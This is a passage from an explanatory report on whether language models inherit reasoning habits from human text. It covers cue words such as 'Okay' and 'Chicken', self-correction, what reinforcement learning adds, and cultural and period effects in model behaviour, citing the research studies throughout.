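The habits seem to appear during pretraining, though faintly. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that a pretrained model spontaneously reflected on its own work in about 0.6 percent of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) describes tests of OLMo-2 models at different points in pretraining, using examples designed to lead them to wrong answers. The models corrected some of the errors, and they got better at pointing errors out as pretraining went on. The researchers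 were surprised to find this much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web text. Recent web pages may include some text written by models, so this result doesn't prove that the habit came from people.

### How "Chicken" became a reasoning cue

A model may be able to reflect even if it rarely does. The chess model that played poorly after random moves had a similar ability that it didn't use until Karvonen altered its internal state. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) got a comparable effect by choosing the first two tokens of a model's answer.

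They used Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose developers have released its training data. They supplied the first two tokens of the answer, a full stop followed by a blank line and then the word "Okay", and the model wrote the rest. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-14B rose from 72 to 87 percent when its answers began with "Alright,".

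The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They took the 20 openings the model was most likely to write on a few practice problems and chose the one that led to the most agreement among the model's repeated attempts. The openings contain no advice on solving problems. Some other openings led to answers that were about twice as long as those the model wrote with no fixed opening, but less accurate, so the chosen openings do more than add length. When Wang and colleagues put random tokens after the blank line instead of "Okay", accuracy was between 33 and 47 percent.

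If x is the problem, c is the opening and y is the rest of the answer, the probability that a model writes the whole answer is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Supplying the "Okay" opening changes how often answers begin that way, but not how often checking follows it. Without a supplied opening, the base model began with "Okay" only about 14 percent of the time. The word acts as a clue to what kind of text is coming, just as one line of checking suggests that the writer tends to check their work. Phrases about checking appeared in 97 percent of the answers that began with "Okay", but in only 5 percent of those that began with "To".

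Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data contained synthetic reasoning traces, and 83 percent of them began with "Okay". To test whether this caused the effect, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and repeated the mid-training. Answers that began with "Chicken" were then right 37 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent after the same training on unedited data. When the researchers did the same with the full 100 billion tokens, 77 percent of these answers were right.

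When asked to factor an algebraic expression, the model trained on unedited data followed the word "Chicken" with an invented problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on edited data wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the algebra problem. It still described a chicken as a bird in other contexts.

The researchers could also remove the effect. When they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents, answers that began with "Okay" were almost never right, because the model tended to write a new question instead of solving the one it had. Starting with "Chicken" still worked. The effect of an instruction in the prompt also depended on the training data. After the researchers changed "step by step" to "duck duck goose" throughout the data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" gave 17 percent accuracy, up from 6, while "Think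 step by step" gave 15.

A model can learn a cue from very few examples. In SmolLM3-3B, another open model, reasoning traces made up only 0.55 percent of the tokens in the training stage that Wang and colleagues repeated. Changing "Okay" to "Chicken" in fewer than 1,500 places raised the accuracy of answers beginning with "Chicken" from 1 to 12 percent.

The word that triggers the reasoning is therefore largely arbitrary, unlike the reasoning that follows it. Replacing "okay" left nearly all of the traces' content unchanged, including the steps that showed how to check a calculation.

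Part of the effect also seems to arise before the model trains on the traces. Opening with "Okay" already improved Olmo-3-7B's accuracy at the end of pretraining, and it still helped after the researchers removed the word from the mid-training data. "Hmm" worked almost as well as an opening, even though only 13 of about 149,000 traces began with it. People write "okay" and "hmm" when they think aloud on forums, and the model may have learned the association there. It could also have learned it from the middle of the traces, where "hmm" can occur.

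None of the openings Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much. This fits the finding that a smaller Llama model showed few of the four habits.

### Learning from other models' work

The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists some sources of these traces. Five collections of traces made up about 6.5 percent of the 100 billion tokens used in mid-training. One included traces from QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and another included traces from Google's Gemini. When Olmo-3-7B begins a solution with "Okay, let's see", it is at least partly imitating models that had learned from human text.

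In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often open models wrote the word "wait" at different stages of training. On MATH-500 problems, Olmo-3-7B wrote it 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. The researchers also examined 14 models that developers had trained on reasoning traces, starting from base models that hardly ever wrote the word, and found that 13 had picked it up. A model from Nvidia began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that models copy whichever words their traces use.

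These comparisons show at which stage of training the word appeared, but that stage added other new data besides the traces, so the traces may not be the cause. The "Chicken" experiment helps to isolate their effect, because its two versions of the data differed only in the edited word.

Details such as these are useful for the third test of inheritance, which looks for marks of a particular practice that the task doesn't require. Scholars work out which manuscript a scribe copied from by looking for shared copying errors. Similarly, "okay" and "wait" are good evidence of descent, but the nearest ancestors are other models. Unlike the layout of French long division, neither word belongs to a particular human tradition of doing mathematics. The reasoning habits are part of human practice, but they are too generally useful to identify a particular tradition.

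A habit inherited through another model can still pass the first test, but it is harder to measure how much of it came from people, because the intermediate model may have changed it. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows mathematically that a base model can acquire efficient backtracking by training on traces from a model that learned it through reinforcement learning. A model could therefore inherit a version of the habit that no person ever wrote down.

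### Writing "wait" and checking the work

Copying the word "wait" is easier than learning to check, so a model could do one without the other. Kou and colleagues tested how closely the two go together in the Olmo-3-7B base model. They gave it partial solutions to continue, some of them correct and others with one planted arithmetic mistake, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. It did so after 47.1 percent of the solutions with a mistake and 19.9 percent of those without. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

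d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Here d′ is −0.073 − (−0.845), or about 0.77. If the word had nothing to do with mistakes, it would be zero. So "wait" does carry some information about errors in this model, although it appeared after fewer than half of the mistakes and often raised a false alarm.

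A model can also try and reject answers without saying so in words. Early in its reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high." Later it mostly tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reason through a series of internal states and write no intermediate steps. On 32 percent of multiple-choice questions, a model held one answer for at least three steps and then changed to another. It was more accurate on those questions than on the rest. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option that most resembled the wording of the question.

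Counting words such as "wait" can therefore overstate or understate how much a model checks its work. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on models that did not initially use "wait", Kou and colleagues found that accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. These models may have learned to check their work silently or improved for other reasons.

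Since manner and substance can come apart, models that reason at length may have acquired more of the manner. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared models trained to reason at length with models that weren't. They collected 15,282 answers from 15 models, all with 9 billion weights or fewer, on six sets of problems. GPT-4o then recorded which of nine behaviours each answer contained. For each behaviour b, they calculated its lift:

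lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The reasoning models corrected themselves in 21 to 55 percent of their answers, depending on the problems, compared with 3 to 15 percent for the other models. They also considered alternatives and expressed doubt much more often. But on the text problems, the lift was only 12 points for self-correction and 1 point for considering alternatives, and −14 points for expressing doubt. One of the highest lifts, 80 points, was for calibrated confidence (sounding as sure as the reasoning justifies), but the reasoning models were no better at this than the others.

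Self-correction also had a much lower lift than calibrated confidence in two versions of Olmo-3-7B that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. This was true of both versions, although the one trained to reason at length corrected itself in 34.5 percent of its answers and the ordinary one in 1 percent. The imbalance can therefore come from imitating examples, before the model is rewarded for correct answers.

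The 80-point figure is probably inflated, because GPT-4o could see the correct answer when it judged each response. Knowing that an answer is wrong makes it easy to call a confident tone overconfident. But on the text problems, GPT-4o labeled only 3.4 percent of lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, as calibrated, so it wasn't simply giving that label to every correct answer.

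The low lift for self-correction is misleading for a different reason. A model mostly corrects itself after something has gone wrong, so self-correction is most common in answers that were already more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers without making a mistake partway through, and 95 of them are right. In another 100, it does make a mistake partway through. It corrects itself in half of these and gets 60 percent of them right, but it gets only 20 percent right in the other half. Self-correction adds 40 points when there is a mistake to correct. But across all 200 answers, the model is right in 60 percent of those with a correction and 70 percent of those without one, so the lift is −10 points.

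The real data show the same kind of effect. Among answers in which GPT-4o had found at least one failure of reasoning, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues also had a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length answer each of 250 problems eight times. Its answers with a self-correction were right 27 points more often, compared with 8 points for the ordinary version. Self-correction therefore seems to be more than a matter of style, although the researchers describe these results as associations, and a correction may be more likely in an attempt that was recoverable anyway.

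Expressed doubt fared worse. Its negative lift is reasonable in itself, because sensible people also sound less sure when they are wrong. But when the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B answered the same question eight times, the answers that expressed doubt were right about as often as the others. The doubt may have reflected how hard the question was, but it gave almost no indication of which attempts were wrong, and people need to know that to check their work.

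## Does reinforcement learning refine inherited strategies or create new ones?

Reinforcement learning rewards right answers however a model reaches them, so it seems the stage of training most likely to produce a strategy that nobody wrote down. But Gandhi and colleagues found that a Llama model improved much more from the same rewards after it had trained on text that showed checking and backtracking. This suggests that reinforcement learning builds on strategies the model has already learned from text. Researchers disagree about whether it ever creates new ones.

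### How a reward changes a model

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program scores each answer against the rest of its group. If m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation, the score is A = (r − m) / s.
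4. Training adjusts the weights so that tokens in answers with a positive score become more probable and tokens in answers with a negative score become less probable.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers and four are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the right answers worked backwards from the goal and most of the wrong ones didn't, training makes working backwards more likely, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

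If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A strategy that the model never tries can't earn a reward, however good it is.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they change 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Once the models were almost perfect at each operation separately, Qu gave them problems that mixed the two. None of the models solved any of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each.

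Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, went on to solve 48 percent of the problems. Qu found in its logs that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough to start from. One of the other two models also improved once it had a starting point. It got 6 percent right after 100 worked examples of mixed problems, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45 percent.

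### One attempt or many

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before reinforcement learning, researchers let it try many times. Pass@1 is the proportion of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the proportion that it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the standard estimate for that problem is

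pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. One right answer in four attempts gives a pass@1 of 1/4 and a pass@2 of 1 − 3/6, or 1/2.

If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 a lot but hardly change pass@k when k is large. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found roughly this in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@1 on olympiad-level problems not used in training rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 percent. Training apparently shifted the model toward approaches that often worked and away from some that worked occasionally.

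The same pattern appeared on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems. With many attempts, the base model solved 23 of them. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts could guess the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, so the base model's successes after many attempts were mostly not luck.

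By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, beat its base model at every tested value of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. In these experiments, then, models learned new ways of solving problems from text, while rewards made them more consistent in using ways they already had.

### Learning when to use a step

A model that can already carry out the steps of a solution may still use them at the wrong moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether reinforcement learning mainly corrects this. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by function. For each category, they found a vector that, when added to the base model's internal state, made the base model more likely to write that kind of step. The base model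 then wrote the answers, while the trained model's internal state determined which vector to add and when.

For four models trained with reinforcement learning alone, this closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the trained one on mathematical problems, although it affected only 5 to 12 percent of tokens. When the researchers chose the categories at random in two of these models, they closed 20 to 28 percent of the gap. For four models trained on another model's solutions, the full method closed only 11 percent, which again suggests that those models had learned steps their base models lacked.

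Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to the trained model's choice of next token, so the vectors may contain some of what reinforcement learning taught that model, and not only what the base model already had. The researchers also acknowledge that the low figure for the other four models could be due to a weakness in their method for finding the vectors.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied Qwen3-4B-Base, whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems reinforcement learning had raised from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They had the base model write the answers again, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Starting the answer with "Alright" and letting the base model write the rest recovered 35 percent of the gain.

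The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent amounts to about 250 borrowed choices per answer, each of which influenced the text that followed. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6 percent were openings or words such as "Wait". When Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" after certain headings, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent, so the word evidently helps only in the right place.

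Even if reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally, that can be a substantial gain. In Chen and Klahr's study, most of the children who got questions and no lesson could run a controlled test occasionally but not reliably, the equivalent of a respectable pass@k and a poor pass@1. The lesson taught children to run controlled tests much more consistently.

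A learning strategy includes knowing when to use each step, and a model can apparently acquire much of this knowledge from rewards. If so, the model inherits only part of the strategy. It gets the steps from human text, directly or through other models, and learns when to use them from its own successes and failures.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaZero

Some developers have tried to leave human examples out of this process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that went straight from next-token training to reinforcement learning, without first being trained on worked solutions. DeepSeek skipped this step partly because the solutions people write often leave out reflection and checking. It rewarded the model only for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

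During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's model improved its pass@1 score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model's answers became much longer, it increasingly reconsidered its steps and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began to write "wait" far more often. DeepSeek presents this as a model developing advanced strategies by itself.

An appendix to the same report makes that harder to accept. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English, from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek says that these included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning included no human demonstrations of reasoning, but the model had already trained on many. We also can't tell from the large rise in pass@1 how many of the problems the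 base model would have solved with more attempts.

Reinforcement learning did make DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning less like human writing in one respect, as the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When DeepSeek rewarded a smaller model for keeping to one language, its performance fell slightly. A reward for right answers does not preserve human conventions that don't help the model reach them, so a strategy could come from people and gradually lose the details that would identify its source.

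AlphaZero is a much clearer case of learning without human examples. Like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, this Google DeepMind program began by playing Go at random and improved by playing against itself. It had the rules, which people had invented, and the result of each game, but no human games to copy. It developed its strategies through its own play and became stronger than the best human players.

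Several features of Go made this possible. The board has only 361 points where a player can put a stone. Every game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a reward. Self-play supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, and a computer can play millions of games exactly according to the rules.

A language model, by contrast, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, often thousands of times, before it gets any reward. Picking tokens at random would almost never solve an AIME problem. Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on language therefore needs a pretrained model to produce the first successes, and that this also limits what the training can discover. When the model departs far from the text it learned to predict, it mostly writes nonsense, and training makes such departures even rarer.

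### Problems just beyond the training range

Longer training or better-chosen problems might overcome this limit. ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) is the usual evidence for longer training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) describe it as arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

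Other results on training length are mixed. In Yue and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 kept falling between 150 and 450 steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that after progress seemed to have stopped, 2,000 more steps raised a model's accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. It also examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning, but the base model solved all of them when given up to 64 attempts.

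The choice of problems seems to matter at least as much. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a model with 100 million weights entirely on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve, so they knew exactly what it had learned from. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

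On problems as long as those used in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42 percent when the rewarded problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. Rewarding much easier or much harder problems did not reliably help. This could explain why researchers disagree. Standard mathematics tests resemble a lot of pretraining text, so a base model given enough attempts has usually solved most of what a model trained with reinforcement learning can solve.

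Even here, the model needed some relevant pretraining. The researchers also varied the share of pretraining data that consisted of very simple problems in a particular story setting. When that share was 0.1 percent or less, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting. At 1 percent, it could, even for problems that took 20 operations. The model was tiny and had never trained on ordinary text, so these thresholds may not apply to larger models.

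### New procedures from old steps

Suppose someone adds 3 to a number, doubles the result and gets 16. A person can find the number by undoing each step, which gives 8 and then 5, or by calling it x and solving an equation. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a small Qwen model one or both of these strategies, using an unfamiliar arithmetic with renamed numbers. In some problems the models had to find the result of a series of steps, and in others the starting number. The researchers then rewarded right answers to longer problems.

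A copy that had learned only to work forwards never came up with undoing the steps, and it solved about 11 percent of the find-the-start problems both before and after reinforcement learning. A copy that had learned both strategies but chose between them at random improved from 47 to 96 percent overall, mostly because it learned which strategy suited which problem. When the researchers chained several problems together, reinforcement learning helped only if the model had already trained on chains of two. Qu's experiment suggests this is likely because a model with no examples of chaining almost never completes a chain and so earns no rewards for it.

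Abdulsalam and colleagues got a different result by using a task that favored shortcuts. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of letters, one rule at a time. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to apply the rules one by one on the harder problems.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps into shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and it repeatedly reused them on new problems. But the model needed to see several simplifying steps in a row during pretraining, and seeing them equally often but more scattered was not enough.

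The researchers then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on logic circuits. They first showed it how to simplify a circuit one element at a time. It then learned shortcuts through rewards and applied them correctly to circuits with new variable names. On seven of nine test circuits, it also dropped a part that is always false, a shortcut that was neither demonstrated nor needed in training.

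The model here can be described as either refining old steps or creating a new strategy. A strategy can be new even when its parts are familiar. The control-of-variables strategy, which people invented, also combines ordinary abilities, such as setting up two cases, spotting how they differ and comparing the results. But if any unfamiliar sequence of steps counted as a new strategy, so would almost every long answer a model writes. The most useful test is whether the model has acquired a combination that it can use again. By that standard, Abdulsalam and colleagues' models created a new strategy, though only from steps that earlier training had supplied.

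### What would count as a new learning strategy

A model could reach a new result with an inherited strategy, just as mathematicians often prove new theorems with standard methods. Better evidence that reinforcement learning had created a new strategy would be a procedure that the base model almost never uses, even when it gets many attempts and its answer starts with a favourable opening such as "Alright".

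Even a thousand failed attempts can't show that a base model never uses a procedure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning. If the base model used a procedure once in 100,000 attempts, it would appear about 50 times in that many answers, and rewards could strengthen it. A test of 1,024 attempts would have only a 1 percent chance of including it. Researchers would therefore also need to search the training data for the procedure, which they can do only when developers release the data.

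The procedure should also help the model learn something. The shortcuts for rewriting strings and simplifying circuits help a model solve later problems, so they meet this report's definition of a learning strategy. They meet it only narrowly, because each saves steps on one kind of puzzle and doesn't help the model investigate anything else.

A more convincing case might involve the eight switches, only one of which turns on a light. Suppose researchers removed from a model's training text every description of testing half the candidates at once, then rewarded the model for finding the right switch in as few tries as possible. If it began testing half the switches at a time, and later did the same to find which ingredient had spoiled a recipe, it would have acquired from rewards a learning strategy that people have long used, without inheriting it from them.

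## Do models inherit the habits of particular cultures and periods?

Habits peculiar to one culture or period are good cases for the third test of inheritance, because a model is unlikely to develop them independently, especially if other communities do just as well without them.

The strength of this kind of evidence depends on a ratio:

P(habit | inherited) / P(habit | found independently)

Suppose 90 percent of models that learned from people would check their answers, and so would 75 percent of models that had worked everything out alone. Seeing a model check its answers would then multiply the odds that it learned from people by only 1.2. For a local custom, the figures might be 60 percent and 2 percent, and seeing the custom would multiply the odds by 30.

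### When logic conflicts with belief

Many people accept the argument that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that ends with "some students are professors". Neither argument is valid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might not include any students. People are partly judging the arguments by how believable their conclusions are instead of by their reasoning.

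In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models do the same. The models, from 2022 and 2023, were Chinchilla, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and three versions of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people. On arguments like the one about students, people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

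In another task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break it, but people often choose D and 3. They do better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the PaLM 2 versions.

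This looks like inheritance, but the researchers point out that people and models could have acquired the bias separately. Most of what a learner encounters is believable, so one that is unsure of its logic does well to consider whether a conclusion is plausible. Imagine a model that can tell from an argument's form whether it is valid, but is right only 70 percent of the time. If 80 percent of arguments with believable conclusions are valid, and the form of one of them looks wrong, the probability that it is valid anyway is

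(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should still call it valid. It would show the human bias without having copied anyone's mistake.

The errors on the card task are weak evidence against the explanation that the models simply copied people's errors. People tended to pick the cards named in the rule. The models picked those cards less often and picked cards the rule doesn't cover, such as F, more often. But when the researchers scored the answers differently, the models' errors were in some cases closer to people's.

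Beliefs affect people's reasoning in so many studies that finding the same effect in a model doesn't show which culture or period it came from, though how far people set their beliefs aside does seem to vary with schooling, as Luria's interviews suggested. It would be more informative to test whether a model has a bias typical of one group.

### Which people do models resemble?

Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard, because they belong to the same category. Others pair shampoo with hair, because people wash hair with shampoo. Psychologists call the preference for categories analytic and the preference for relationships holistic. Which preference someone has could affect how they learn, since a person who groups things by category may be quicker to extend a new fact about one member to the rest.

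In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave 20 such triads to a model they call simply GPT. They queried it 1,100 times and compared its average with results from 31 human populations. The average was closest to the results from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Psychologists call such societies WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic.

A single average is weak evidence that a model inherited a habit from a particular population, because any average would be close to some population's. "Hair" and "beard" also occur in similar sentences, so a model might pair them for that reason alone and resemble the Dutch by coincidence.

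Atari and colleagues have stronger evidence about values. They asked GPT questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers on 262 measures with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70 across 49 countries). This figure comes from the survey, although the paper's abstract presents it as a result about thinking tasks. A profile of 262 answers is much harder to match by accident than one average. GPT's profile was still an outlier compared with every human population, so the resemblance was only partial.

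Newer models show a similar lean. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that the survey answers of DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were close to those of people in the United States. Prompts in Chinese or about Chinese culture did not bring the models' answers close to those of people in China. But these answers are opinions, and a model can pick up a community's opinions without its ways of finding things out.

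### The same questions in Chinese and English

Comparing one model's answers in two languages avoids some of these problems. The weights stay the same, so any consistent difference must come from the prompt. If a model's predictions depend on who might have written the text so far, a prompt in Chinese should make Chinese writers' habits more likely to appear in the answer.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reported such a difference in GPT-4 and found it again in ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each psychological measure 100 times in each language, and the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science.

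*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes some of the questions the models were asked. One was whether cigarettes are healthy, given that all things made of plants are healthy and cigarettes are made of plants. The models were more likely to accept this conclusion as logically valid when prompted in English, and more likely to reject it as implausible when prompted in Chinese. Chinese prompts also led them to explain people's behaviour more by the situation and less by personality. These differences match ones that psychologists have reported between East Asians and Westerners.

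The 100 runs make the evidence look stronger than it is. Sun and Wang (2025) point out in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that the syllogism task had only four items. They also say that Lu and colleagues set the models to give nearly the same answer every time. Asking four questions 100 times shows how consistently a model answers them, but gives little evidence of how it would answer other questions.

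Sun and Wang then tried similar tasks on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, with 30 to 60 items each. The language of the prompt did not significantly affect how any of the models judged syllogisms. It did make a difference for three of them when they explained people's behaviour, but it shifted Qwen3's ratings in the opposite direction from those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5.

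Sun and Wang could not repeat the study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their items. Sun and Wang's syllogisms varied in whether the conclusion fitted collectivist values, whereas the conclusion about cigarettes is plainly implausible. The task about behaviour has a more serious problem, because Sun and Wang told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers more like Chinese ones. Sun and Wang's instruction could therefore have hidden the difference they were looking for.

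Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave triads such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog" to GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. Higher scores mean a stronger preference for pairing by relationship:

| Model | Chinese prompts | English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

When the language changed, GPT-4o shifted in the direction that human studies would predict and ERNIE 4.5 shifted in the opposite direction, so language seemed to make no difference when averaged over the two models. Both models also preferred relationships to categories in both languages, whereas Atari and colleagues had found a mostly WEIRD pattern. The two studies used different triads and models, but a preference that reverses this easily is weak evidence of which culture a model inherited it from.

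Training after pretraining may hide some cultural habits. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE 4.5 in English how often it would ideally like to feel calm emotions, it gave the highest rating in every run. They attribute this to training models to be cheerful assistants. Testing base models could show whether the cultural differences exist before that training, but they didn't test any.

Models don't reliably reproduce cultural differences in how people use even very common words. For example, English speakers use "this" and "that" differently from how Chinese speakers use the equivalent words. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) found no such difference in five recent models, which defaulted to English-centred reasoning. On present evidence, models have inherited a Western tilt in their stated values, but it is much less clear whether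 they have inherited any culture's style of thinking.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

Removing every trace of one culture from a web-sized body of text would be very difficult, but it is easier in principle to remove the influence of a later period, because researchers can exclude everything published after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a vintage model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

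Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two were similar at basic language understanding and working with numbers.

On material from the period, however, talkie does better than its twin. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When a question asked for a missing phrase or sentence, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for its twin. On questions of knowledge and inference, many of them from period textbooks and reference books, talkie did so 44.0 percent of the time and its twin 34.1 percent.

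The twins differ only in their training text, so this is good evidence that a model picks up traits of the period its training text comes from. It is weaker evidence about ways of learning, because familiar facts and wording could explain the whole advantage. When models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than the vintage ones.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether vintage models could learn something that didn't exist in 1930. They gave short Python problems to pairs of vintage and modern models trained with varying amounts of computation. The prompt included other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they solved a few problems and improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

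The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet:

new position = (old position + 5) mod 26

The model had to write the decoder. It copied the line and changed the plus to a minus, which Levine and colleagues take as a sign that it understood inverse functions. They may be right, but a model that made this change only 3 percent of the time would have a 95 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

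Python didn't exist before 1931, so the model can't have inherited habits from Python programmers. Its success fits the earlier evidence that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't depend on human text about the subject. But copying a function and changing one sign falls far short of the strategies programmers teach one another, such as trying a program on a simple input to see where it fails.

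### Scanning errors, late volumes and modern judges

Vintage models are less separate from the present than their dates suggest, and they learn from worse text. Software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions did only 30 percent as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. If talkie lacks a strategy that its twin has, the cause could be garbled text rather than the text's date. Newer transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

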